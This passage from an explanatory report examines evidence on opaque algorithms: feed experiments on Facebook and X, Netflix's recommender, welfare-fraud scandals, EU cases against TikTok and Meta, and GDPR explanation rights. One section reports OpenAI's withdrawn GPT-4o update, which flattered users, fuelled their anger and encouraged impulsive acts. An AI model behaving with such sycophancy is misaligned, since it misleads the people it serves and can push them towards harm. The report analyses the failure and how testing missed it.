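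*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* describes another experiment from the same project. For 23,377 users, researchers cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third. This had no measurable effect on eight attitudes, including belief in false claims.

The comparison between feeds had a flaw that the published paper didn't mention. Around the election, Meta made 63 emergency changes to its usual ranking to limit false claims about voter fraud. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) objected that this altered the ranked feed, in which Guess and colleagues had reported 40.9% less untrustworthy content than in the chronological one. In separate data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% after the election.

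If the emergency changes caused that whole drop and applied throughout the experiment, Facebook's normal ranking would have cut untrustworthy content by only about 22%. This estimate is probably too low, because the drop began on 3 November, almost six weeks into the experiment, and the two teams defined untrustworthy sources differently. The objection also applies more to what people saw than to what they believed. Still, the experiment tested an unusually careful version of Facebook. The public still doesn't know exactly when most of the changes took effect.

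Critics also questioned Meta's role. The University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* states that Meta could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, and that the academics had the final say over what they wrote. Michael Wagner, whose job was to evaluate the collaboration, called the studies rigorous but concluded that Meta had set the agenda in ways that made the researchers less independent.

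A further objection is that even experiments of this size may miss the effects of a few months with a different feed. *New research on social media during the 2020 election, and my predictions* describes an earlier expectation that the effects would be too small for the experiments to detect reliably. But for knowledge of the news, the margin of error was just under 0.03 standard deviations, so an effect of 0.12, the size researchers later found on X, would probably have shown up.

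### Switching X's feed on and off

In 2023, X let its users choose between a ranked feed called "For you" and a chronological one called "Following". Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, used this choice to run an experiment without X's cooperation. They recruited active US users through the survey company YouGov, randomly assigned each person to one of the feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. In all, 4,965 people completed the study.

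Before the experiment, 76% of them had used the ranked feed, which was the default, and 24% the chronological one. The researchers could therefore measure what happens when people switch the algorithm on as well as when they switch it off. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between people who switched and people who stayed on their old feed:

| | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
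|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Gave priority to issues Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considered the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacked a positive view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the differences in the middle column are statistically significant, and none in the right-hand column is. On an index of every question about policy and current events, switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. If opinions follow a bell curve, that would move someone from the middle of a group of 100 to about 55th place. Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the shift. Neither switching the algorithm on nor switching it off changed which party people identified with or how hostile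 they felt towards the other party.

A browser extension recorded the top 100 posts in X's ranked and chronological feeds for several hundred participants. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the ranked feed and 14.6% of the chronological one. The ranked feed also had a larger share of posts from political activists (27.3% against 21.5%) and a smaller share from news organisations (11.3% against 26.7%). Its posts had almost five times as many likes on average. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), Walter Quattrociocchi of Sapienza University in Rome attributes the conservative shift to a system that promotes whatever attracts attention, which happened to be more conservative in that time and place. This fits X's published formula, which scores posts by predicted actions such as likes and replies.

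### Why switching off may change so little

Gauthier and colleagues think the effect lasts because of the accounts people follow. Participants who switched the algorithm on began to follow conservative activists it had shown them. Following an account also puts its posts in the chronological feed. By the end, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher in these participants' chronological feeds than in the feeds of people who had never switched. Someone who has used the ranked feed for years has probably followed such accounts already, so posts from those accounts still appear after the algorithm is switched off.

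This could also explain the Meta results. Guess and colleagues took the algorithm away from people who were used to it and found no change in attitudes. Attitudes also didn't detectably change when people on X gave up the ranked feed. Neither experiment detected an effect of changing the feed on affective polarisation, and neither tested what would happen if a Facebook user got a ranked feed for the first time.

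People who quit a platform also stop seeing posts from the accounts they follow. If the explanation is right, quitting should therefore have a larger effect than switching to a chronological feed. Gauthier and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who temporarily left Facebook in 2018 became less polarised. In a similar experiment in 2020, quitting appeared to reduce support for Trump, but the effect did not meet the threshold its researchers had set in advance.

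The difference between switching on and switching off is unlikely to be due to chance. If the effect were symmetrical, switching off would have moved the index 0.12 standard deviations in a liberal direction. Instead, it moved 0.02 in a conservative direction, with a margin of error of less than 0.05.

But the two groups differed from the start. The roughly 1,200 people who began on the chronological feed had chosen it over the default. They were slightly older, more of them had degrees, and they used X more for serious news. Adjusting for these differences didn't change the result, but it couldn't account for unmeasured ones. For example, people who opt out of an algorithm may also react to it differently. The evidence about followed accounts is even more limited, because only 556 of these people let the researchers see whom they followed.

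X could also have altered its ranking during the study without telling anyone, as Meta did in 2020. The experiment is good evidence that a feed can shift political views, but X has since replaced the ranking model, so the experiment doesn't show which way today's feed would shift them.

### Moving one kind of post

Switching to a chronological feed changes many things at once, including the number of jokes and the age of the posts. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed only one in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. In the published version, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), they complain that platforms "hold the sole power" to study the effects of ranking. They got around this with a browser extension that reordered X's ranked feed before the user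 saw it.

The extension sent each feed to a server, where an LLM checked political posts for eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. A post that expressed at least four of them counted as polarising. In one experiment, with 727 Americans, the extension moved these posts far down the feed for a random group and left the feed unchanged for the rest. In another, with 529, it added polarising posts to the feeds of a random group. Each experiment lasted ten days in the summer of 2024, and the extension left all feeds unchanged for the first three days for comparison.

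Afterwards, participants rated how warmly they felt towards people in the other party, from 0 to 100. Those who saw fewer polarising posts were 2.1 points warmer than their comparison group, and those who saw more were 2.5 points colder than theirs. Piccardi and colleagues equate each difference to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between Americans of different parties, which makes a small difference sound large. Both estimates are also uncertain, and the plausible range for the warmer group was 0.15 to 4.06 points.

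The changes also affected how angry and sad people felt while scrolling, but not the emotions they reported in the survey afterwards. About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their use of X, so they probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Nobody checked whether the warmth lasted beyond the following day or so.

This experiment found an effect on hostility, while Gauthier and colleagues found none. One plausible reason is that it cut people's exposure to hostile posts by 91%, a much larger change than in their study. The result shows that such posts affect people, but not that X's algorithm makes users more hostile than a chronological feed would.

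Piccardi and colleagues used an LLM to reorder posts selected by another black box. They didn't need to explain how the LLM judged a post, because they had tested it on other posts and found that it agreed with trained human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other.

### What Netflix can test and outsiders can't

*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that only Netflix could run, covering 8,559,252 subscribers for 60 days in early 2025. Some subscribers kept the recommender as it was on the first day, while the others received every improvement Netflix's engineers released. These improvements included changes to the models' design and to how much the models learned from actions such as a thumbs-up.

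The researchers tested whether better recommendations concentrate viewing on a few hits. They measured concentration by squaring each title's share of the total and adding up the squares. Three titles with shares of 50%, 25% and 25% give 0.375, and three equal shares give 0.333. The improvements lowered this index by 5.7% for titles recommended and 1.2% for titles played. The most popular 5% of titles lost share, mainly to those just below them in the upper half of the ranking, while the less popular half barely gained.

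Aridor and colleagues suggest that a recommender defaults to hits when it has too little data to tell who would like a less popular title, and that better models need less data. The results fit this explanation but can't confirm it, because the experiment tested several kinds of improvement together. Although Netflix has the code, the parameters and the logs, it still had to count plays to learn what its improvements did.

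Total viewing rose by 0.37%. Viewers also gave more titles a thumbs-up, though the share of titles that received one fell slightly, perhaps because the extra viewing included programmes people liked less. The same percentage of the 97 billion hours people watched on Netflix in the first half of 2026 would be about 360 million hours.

Outsiders could not realistically detect a change that small. In the autoplay study, the 21-minute change was about 42% of normal daily viewing, more than a hundred times the effect of Netflix's improvements. The number of people needed grows with the square of that ratio, so Schaffner and colleagues would have needed roughly a million participants instead of 76. Netflix could test autoplay on a million subscribers and follow them for a year.

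All the researchers on the Netflix paper worked for the company. That is no reason to disbelieve the numbers, but outsiders can't repeat the experiment and see only the results Netflix lets its staff publish. Companies such as YouTube and TikTok also run experiments routinely, as Kim and Lee note, but outside experiments on video recommendation remain scarce.

Independent researchers depend on what the product lets a user change. They could study autoplay because Netflix added an off switch in 2020, and X's feed because it had two tabs. The extension that rearranged feeds worked only in a desktop browser and could use only posts that X had already sent to at least one participant. Researchers can't study fraud detection this way, because banks won't let customers switch off the checks. An outsider also can't find out what would happen if YouTube gave less weight to watch time, although an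 engineer there could probably set up the test in an afternoon.

### Single choices, long periods and whole societies

A field experiment measures an average effect, even when a company with unlimited access runs it. About one more person in every 18 came to see the Trump investigations as unacceptable among those who switched X's algorithm on than among those who didn't. Nobody can tell which of the people who came to that view with the algorithm on would have done so anyway. The experiment also doesn't explain why a particular post was fourth in somebody's feed one morning.

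The experiments on feeds lasted between ten days and three months. Many people have used a ranked feed for over a decade, and its effects may build up, fade or reverse over that time. If Gauthier and colleagues are right that early exposure determines whom people follow, someone's first weeks on a platform may matter most. But Gauthier and colleagues studied people who were already active users.

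Researchers also can't infer what would happen if everyone switched. A person with a chronological feed still reads posts by people who write for the algorithm, and posts reshared by friends whose feeds are ranked. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* makes this objection to the Meta experiment. If ranking rewards angry posts, politicians and journalists may learn to write more of them. Both groups in the experiment would then see more angry posts, so comparing the groups would not reveal this effect.

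Researchers can't randomly assign a feed to a whole society, so some simulate the change instead. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) models a chronological feed for every user. In the simulation, users retweeted 1.5 fewer posts each on average, but in a third of the runs they engaged more than before, apparently depending on the month. The model assumes that people with a chronological feed see only prominent accounts they have already retweeted, so it can show how attention would spread among those accounts, but not whether people would go on to follow different ones.

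## Investigations after harm: welfare fraud, social media and chatbots

Fraud detection systems and social media feeds sometimes cause harm across a whole society. Official investigators may then get internal emails, training data and sworn testimony that no outside researcher could obtain. Like a medical case report on a single patient, an investigation examines one system closely. It can establish how that system did harm and whether its opacity was the cause.

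Some of the most detailed investigations concern welfare fraud detection. Governments look for welfare fraud much as banks look for payment fraud, using a rule or model to flag cases for officials to act on. But a bank's mistake usually costs the customer a payment, whereas a government can mistakenly demand years of benefits back.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From the mid-2000s until 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and made them repay their childcare benefits, often tens of thousands of euros per family. Early estimates put the number of parents at about 26,000, but the government has since recognised more than 40,000 as victims. The cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021.

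In 2017 the Dutch national ombudsman reported that a fraud team had stopped the benefits of 232 families in 2014 because it suspected the childminding agency they used. The team had not first established that any of the families had done something wrong. In 2020 a parliamentary committee questioned ministers and officials under oath and called its report *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"). The Dutch data protection authority, which could demand the tax authority's records, found that the tax authority had used people's nationality in unlawful and discriminatory ways, including as an input to a risk model, and fined it 2.75 million euros in 2021.

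The tax authority had used that model since 2013. It scored applications for benefits, and officials checked the ones with the highest scores. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the officials got no information about why a score was high, so they didn't know what was suspicious about the application.

The model only selected people for checks, but the ruinous bills came from how the tax authority interpreted the law. Parents who couldn't document a small part of their childcare costs had to repay the whole year's benefit. In a hypothetical case, a parent who had received 10,000 euros and couldn't prove a contribution of 200 euros had to repay all 10,000. The authority also refused payment plans to parents it had labelled as acting with intent or gross negligence. Parents could go to court, but the country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing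 interpretation until October 2019. Some parents who asked for their files received pages that officials had almost completely blacked out.

Opacity therefore explains at most part of the scandal. If the officials had known the reasons for each score, they might have spared some parents a pointless check, but the parents who failed a check would still have owed just as much. The 232 families lost their benefits because a team of people suspected their childminding agency, and explaining the model would not have changed that.

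### Rotterdam's model, and Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair one

From 2017 to 2021, the city of Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to choose which welfare recipients to investigate. The newsroom Lighthouse Reports asked public bodies across Europe for the code of such systems, and Rotterdam was the only city willing to share it. For *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), published with the magazine *WIRED*, the reporters obtained the trained model, the list of its 315 inputs and the training data, which is more access than most auditors get.

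The model consisted of 500 decision trees. Its inputs included age, sex, command of Dutch and caseworkers' personal impressions of welfare recipients. The reporters ran invented profiles through the model, changing one fact at a time, then compared the scores of different groups. Being a woman, having children or speaking little Dutch tended to raise the score. The model was only slightly better than chance at identifying people who had broken the rules.

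The model's complexity hid the bias from anyone who tried to read its decision trees, but testing could still reveal it. Staff with the same files could have made the same comparisons in 2017. Rotterdam's court of audit warned in 2021 that the model could produce biased results, and the city stopped using it that year. So secrecy probably delayed the discovery by several years. The bias came from people's choices about which information the model would use, and from training data on past investigations, which didn't represent everyone on welfare.

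Amsterdam tried to avoid these problems. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025), by *MIT Technology Review*, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw*, describes Smart Check, a model meant to flag new welfare applications for closer review. It used 15 inputs, such as the applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and left out sex, nationality and age. It was an interpretable model with a readable curve for each input, so a caseworker could see what had raised a score. The city paid consultants to test it for bias, consulted welfare recipients, and later shared several versions of the model with the reporters.

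The tests found that the first version wrongly flagged applicants with a migration background more often than others, even though it had no input for nationality. The city changed how much each past case counted in training until most of the gap disappeared. In 2023 the city tried the new version for three months on about 1,600 real applications, and this time the model wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. It also flagged more people than the caseworkers did, without finding more real problems. The city dropped the model after spending about half a million euros.

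Smart Check is evidence that a readable model can still be unfair. Everyone involved could follow its calculation, but nobody could tell from it whom the model would wrongly flag in the pilot. They had to count the wrongly flagged people in each group. Those numbers can't have been large with only 1,600 applications, so the reversal may be partly chance. Still, the audit led Amsterdam to stop after three months instead of four years.

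The city's council of welfare recipients had raised a different objection, that the city shouldn't start by suspecting people who apply for help. Making the model fairer or more readable doesn't address this objection.

### Robodebt: a rule anyone could follow

From 2016, Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used no learned model, compared what people on benefits had reported earning with their yearly income in tax records. Where the two differed, it often divided the yearly income by 26 and assumed the person had earned that amount every fortnight.

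The rule works for someone with a steady wage but fails for almost everyone else. Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and lives on benefits. Suppose also that the full benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above $100.

| Per fortnight | First half, in work | Second half, on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | $2,000 | $0 |
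| Averaged income | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit received | $0 | $500 |
| Benefit due on actual income | $0 | $500 |
| Benefit due on averaged income | not claimed | $50 |

She received exactly what she was entitled to. Averaging makes it look as if she was overpaid 450 dollars in each of 13 fortnights, so the government bills her 5,850 dollars. To dispute the bill, she has to find payslips that may be several years old.

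A royal commission, which can compel witnesses and documents, reported on the scheme in 2023. It found that government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging didn't fit the law. Commissioner Catherine Holmes called Robodebt "neither fair nor legal". The commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after the government pursued them for debts. According to figures in a 2021 court settlement, the government had wrongly claimed about 1.7 billion Australian dollars from roughly 433,000 people.

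Opacity played a part at first. The early letters asked people to confirm their yearly income without making clear how the government would use it, so many confirmed a correct number and then got a false debt. Journalists and welfare groups had worked out the flaw and publicised it by early 2017, but the government kept averaging income until November 2019.

The scheme also had an appeals process. Some people took their debts to a tribunal, and several of its members ruled that averaging couldn't prove a debt. The department dropped the debts in those cases but kept using the same method and sending the same letter to other people. It didn't challenge the rulings in a higher forum, where the outcome would have been public.

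### A bank's fraud filter

During the pandemic, many American states paid unemployment benefits on prepaid cards issued by Bank of America. Criminals claimed benefits in other people's names on a huge scale, and thieves stole money from the cards of people who had claimed honestly. When a cardholder reports a theft, the bank is supposed to investigate and usually refund the money.

In 2020 the bank largely replaced those investigations with an automated filter. If a cardholder who had reported a theft triggered the filter, the bank rejected the report and froze the account. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and a second regulator, which could examine the bank's records, concluded in July 2022 that the bank had frozen many honest people's accounts this way and then made it very hard to unfreeze them. They fined the bank 225 million dollars in total and ordered it to compensate customers.

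The filter was a simple set of flags, much closer to the first hypothetical bank's formula than to a neural network. Cardholders couldn't see the flags, and publishing them would have helped the criminals. But honest customers mainly needed somebody at the bank to look at their case before cutting off the money they lived on, and the bank could have done that without revealing how the filter worked.

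### What disclosure would and wouldn't have fixed

People often cite these cases together as proof that governments and banks should open their black boxes. Rotterdam supports that argument best. Outsiders could measure the bias once they had the model and the data, and with the same access in 2017 they could have done so four years before the city stopped using the model. Disclosure would also have helped Dutch parents, who could have challenged the use of nationality if they had known about it.

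Complexity caused less of the harm than the public debate suggests. Of the harmful systems, only the Dutch and Rotterdam models had learned from data. In Rotterdam, simple comparisons of scores were enough to reveal the problem, without an understanding of the model's 500 decision trees. Amsterdam used a readable model instead and still had a similar problem.

The Dutch parents, the Australians and the bank's cardholders all had trouble getting an obvious mistake corrected. Unlike theirs, a working appeal would have stopped the institution from taking or freezing money while the case was open. It would also have required the institution to prove the debt or fraud, so that honest people didn't have to disprove it with old payslips. Successful appeals would have changed the rule. Each Robodebt ruling against averaging confirmed a false positive, which is the information an auditor of a fraud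 system finds hardest to get, but the department kept using averaging despite these rulings.

Explanations are still useful, because someone who doesn't know why the state wants 5,850 dollars can hardly dispute the demand. But knowing the reason helps only if somebody with the power to cancel the demand is obliged to listen to their objection.

### TikTok and Meta before the European Commission

The harm that people attribute to social media is harder to see than a false debt, because it can occur even when no single video is wrong. When the European Commission enforces the Digital Services Act against the largest platforms, it relies on two duties. Article 34 requires a platform to assess the risks its service creates, including how the design of its recommender affects them. Article 35 requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks. A platform can breach both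 duties even if no one can explain why it showed a particular video to a particular person. The Commission has to establish what the company examined, what it overlooked and whether its safeguards work.

The European Commission issued its first findings on these grounds against TikTok on 6 February 2026, over addictive design: endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations. According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), TikTok ignored signs of compulsive use in its risk assessment, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. Users could easily dismiss its screen-time reminders. The Commission wanted TikTok to change the service's basic design, for instance with real breaks and a different recommender. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*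 (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless".

Meta received similar findings about Instagram and Facebook on 10 July. In *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026), the European Commission more specifically demanded that Meta switch off autoplay and endless scrolling by default. It also said that parents need technical skill, time and effort to make Meta's parental controls work. Gaveas (2026) noted in *Κομισιόν κατά Meta για τον «εθιστικό σχεδιασμό» Instagram και Facebook* that Meta responded the same day. Meta had already defended the design of its apps before a jury in Los Angeles.

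In both cases the Commission used the companies' risk reports, internal data and replies to its questions, along with published research and interviews with experts. This is strong evidence about what the companies failed to consider, but weaker evidence for the claim, made in both announcements, that these features shift the brain into "autopilot mode". The Netflix experiment found that autoplay lengthens viewing, but people can watch for longer without watching compulsively.

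The findings of 6 November against TikTok went further, because they concern what the recommender selects. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole" effect, in which the more someone watches videos about sadness, isolation or body image, the more of them the feed supplies. Officials told reporters that they had deliberately studied videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*). One video about what somebody eats in a day is harmless, but they argued that hundreds in a row can damage a vulnerable teenager.

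The investigators obtained internal documents and data and analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists, psychiatrists and specialists in system design. They concluded that TikTok's methods for breaking up such sequences don't work, that refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and that tapping "not interested" stops having an effect after a while. They audited the recommender without trying to explain it, and one official said the tests "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm".

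Outsiders can't yet check the work because the officials kept their test methods secret so that platforms couldn't prepare for them. Banks give the same reason for hiding their thresholds. The public also can't tell from the 20,000 videos how many users end up in such sequences, because what the videos show depends on how the investigators chose them.

Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, found a gap in TikTok's public risk report that anyone can verify. TikTok acknowledges that repeated videos on one theme may harm people even if each video is acceptable. Its main safeguard spreads such videos out, but TikTok doesn't state in the report how much repetition it tolerates. It rates the remaining risk as "medium", and supports this partly with figures on videos it removed for breaking its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. The safeguard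 applies to videos that TikTok doesn't remove, so those figures can't show whether it works or, as Isola points out, whether a user still gets a fifth video on the same theme.

TikTok may have had better evidence of whether its safeguards worked. In August, US senators questioned the company about Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2022 after the app had shown him a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. According to an internal review cited by Martin and first reported by Bloomberg, he was in a control group of about 10% of users, from whom TikTok had withheld changes designed to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. Companies need control groups to find out whether a safeguard works, and this one can't establish what caused any one death. But by comparing the groups, a company can measure the effect of its safeguards directly instead of relying on counts of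 removed videos.

The Commission wants TikTok to base its For You feed on what people explicitly say they want to see rather than on how long they watch. TikTok rejected the November findings as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026).

Independent critics have doubts about the procedure. Verfassungsblog (2026), a forum for constitutional lawyers, noted in March that the Commission hadn't yet published its February findings, and that its press release didn't name the articles TikTok had allegedly broken. *Press-Release Governance* (2026), a July post there on the Meta case, called the legal basis contestable and the decision largely strategic and symbolic. The Act requires platforms to reduce risks but doesn't mention a ban on autoplay, so a court may have to decide how far the Commission can dictate a platform's design.

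All these findings were still preliminary in November 2026. The companies can inspect the evidence and reply, and the procedure has no fixed deadlines, according to Ströbele Romero (2026) in *EU-Kommission hält TikTok-Feed für schädlich*. The Commission says it would rather have the problem fixed than impose a fine. The maximum fine is 6% of turnover, which could be about 11 billion dollars for TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, if it reached the 186 billion in revenue that Stokel-Walker reports it hoped for in 2025. Fines under the Act have so far been much smaller. In December 2025, for example, the Commission fined X 120 million euros.

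### The Los Angeles verdict

Unlike the Commission, a court that awards damages has to decide whether the design harmed a particular person. On 25 March 2026 a jury in Los Angeles decided that it had harmed the plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known in court as Kaley or KGM. She said she had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, and had at times spent up to 16 hours a day on Instagram. She blamed the apps for contributing to her anxiety, depression and suicidal thoughts.

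The jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in her harm. It awarded her 3 million dollars in compensation and another 3 million in punitive damages. It held Meta 70% responsible and Google, which owns YouTube, 30%, according to the University of Sydney's *Meta and Google just lost a landmark social media addiction case* (2026). TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial. A day earlier, a jury in New Mexico had ordered Meta to pay a 375-million-dollar penalty in a case brought by the state.

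Because American law shields platforms from liability for what their users post, Kaley's lawyers challenged design features such as autoplay and endless scrolling. The judge told the jurors to consider how a platform delivers content separately from the content itself. Much of the lawyers' evidence came from inside the companies. According to the University of Sydney, an Instagram employee had written that the staff were "basically pushers", and a YouTube memo reportedly described viewer addiction as a goal. The jurors were able to judge the case without learning why a recommender had picked any particular video.

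Meta argued that Kaley had faced serious difficulties, particularly at home, before she used social media, and that the apps might even have given her an outlet. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, testified that he wasn't trying to maximise the time people spend on its services. YouTube's lawyer pointed out that her medical records never mentioned an addiction to YouTube. YouTube also argued that it isn't a social media platform, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

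The defence had a point that it is hard to know what caused one person's illness, because nobody can observe the same childhood without Instagram. A field experiment would give only an average effect across many people, but a jury hears about one life in detail and has to decide what is more likely than not. Another jury might reasonably have decided differently on the same evidence.

In June, the trial judge refused to set the verdict aside. Meta appealed on 7 July, repeating that teenage mental health "cannot be linked to a single app", according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). YouTube appealed on 13 July. More than 2,000 plaintiffs have similar claims, according to the campaign group EPIC's *Jury Finds Meta and Google Negligent in Landmark Social Media Addiction Case* (2026).

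A second Los Angeles trial ended in settlements, so the public got no second set of findings to show whether another jury would agree. Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial* reported that Meta settled during jury selection, which left Snap as the only defendant. Snap then settled with two teenagers on 2 November, according to Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026). CBS News' *Snap reaches settlement in social media addiction lawsuit ahead of trial* (2026) lists Alphabet and TikTok among the companies that had already settled. The plaintiffs presumably got money sooner than they would have after a verdict and appeals.

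### Why OpenAI's tests missed a flattering chatbot

OpenAI investigated its own failure when it withdrew an overly flattering update to GPT-4o in April 2025. It had access to everything, including the model, the training records and the test results. It published its account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a week after releasing the update. Researchers use "sycophancy" to mean a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. OpenAI acknowledged that, besides flattering people, the update confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

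Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automatic tests of skills such as mathematics and programming, and the results looked good. It also gave the new version to a small share of users and compared their reactions with everyone else's, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers who simply talked to the model said that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had researchers working on sycophancy, but none of the tests that decided whether to release an update measured it. The company released the update because of the good results, despite the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

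The update added users' ratings as a training signal, which favoured answers that people liked. The trial with users then measured whether people liked the updated model's answers. A model with a fault that makes people like its answers more will score better on that test than a model without the fault, and adding more users to the trial wouldn't have fixed this.

OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April. On 27 April it changed the system prompt to limit the flattery, and the next day it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, about 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week. The company promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds to stop a release even when other measurements look good, to add tests for sycophancy, and to give more weight to testers' impressions.

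Opacity made this failure possible but was not the whole cause. With a readable model, a developer might have seen in advance what the new training signal would do. Nobody can read GPT-4o that way, so OpenAI depended on tests. A fairly ordinary test would probably have caught the problem, such as asking the model for opinions on a few hundred bad plans and counting how often it praised them. OpenAI's account is credible partly because it embarrasses the company, but no outside investigator saw the records. If a different internal decision had mattered more, the public would have no way to know.

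### How common are such failures?

These cases can't show how common such failures are. A failure becomes a case report only after it has hurt enough people, or hurt them badly enough, for someone with access to investigate. Thousands of people who each lose a small payment to a faulty fraud check may never learn about one another. Systems that work well rarely get an inquiry, so a list of scandals would look much the same whether it covered one in ten of all such systems or one in ten thousand.

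Uneven access to evidence also skews what is known about these harms. Rotterdam's model became notorious across Europe because the city handed over files that others refused to share. Cities with worse models may have escaped attention by refusing. In the American lawsuits, a company that expects to lose badly has more reason to settle, which keeps some of the strongest cases from reaching a verdict. Even within one scandal, the number of known victims depends on who looks for them. The Dutch count rose by more than half after the government invited parents to apply for compensation.

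To estimate how often systems fail, someone has to check them before anybody complains. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine algorithms used by the Dutch government, some simple and some complex. Only three met all of its basic requirements, such as those on privacy, security and the risk of bias. Auditors chose the nine, so the result isn't an estimate for the whole government, and an algorithm can miss a requirement without harming anyone. In 2024 the same office asked 70 government organisations which AI systems they were using. They listed 433 and had not assessed the risks of more than half.

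## Whether people are owed a reason: law, surveys and arguments

Many of the parents and cardholders in those scandals never learned why an institution had acted against them. In the European Union, people can sometimes demand the reason for an automated decision. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. Under Article 22, a company may make such a decision only if a contract makes it necessary, the person has explicitly agreed or a law permits it. In the first two cases, the person can ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result. Article 15 also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

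Lawyers argued for years over whether this includes the reasons for one particular decision. The GDPR mentions an explanation only in a recital, a non-binding introductory paragraph that courts use to interpret the law. In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* that the GDPR gave people no such right. The EU's highest court has since decided otherwise, in cases about credit.

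### What a credit agency has to explain

A lender refused a loan to someone with a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency. SCHUFA would say only roughly how it calculated scores, not how much each fact counted. It argued that it had merely supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision. In December 2023 the court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise nobody would owe the applicant an explanation, because the lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated and SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain it.

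Payments have the same gap, because a bank may follow a score from a card network. The court's reasoning could extend to the network, although the ruling concerned only credit.

In February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the court ruled on what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, known as CK, a contract for 10 euros a month because of an automated credit check. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) points out that her credit score was good. The court held that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain the "procedure and principles" behind her result in a form she could understand. Neither a complicated formula nor a description of every step would be enough. But the court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.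 A list of Shapley shares might fail that test, because the two invented banks had identical shares but would have treated a change of phone differently.

Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrets. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the GDPR doesn't allow a general exclusion like Austria's, which normally denied access whenever it would expose a trade secret. The court didn't order the company to publish its algorithm. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* (2025), by the law firm Arthur Cox, explains that a company claiming a trade secret must show the information to a court or data protection authority. That body weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see.

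A company can avoid Article 22 by having an employee make the final decision, but the employee has to do more than approve what the machine proposes. In April 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam considered the cases of drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the closures, but the court found their role little more than symbolic and ordered Uber to explain the decisions. In a parallel case, it required the taxi company Ola to explain how it used a score for the probability that a driver was committing fraud. So the GDPR applies to fraud detection, at least when someone loses their work as a result.

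### Where fraud checks are exempt

It is harder to say whether customers are owed a reason for a blocked card payment. The recital that mentions explanations also says national law may allow automated fraud monitoring. Under the EU's 2015 payment services directive, a bank that refuses a payment must tell the customer why "if possible", and how to correct any factual mistake behind the refusal. But it may withhold its reason for blocking a card if disclosure would compromise security. The law also forbids bank staff to tell customers that the bank has reported them for suspected money laundering, so a helpline clerk who won't give a reason may be obeying the law.

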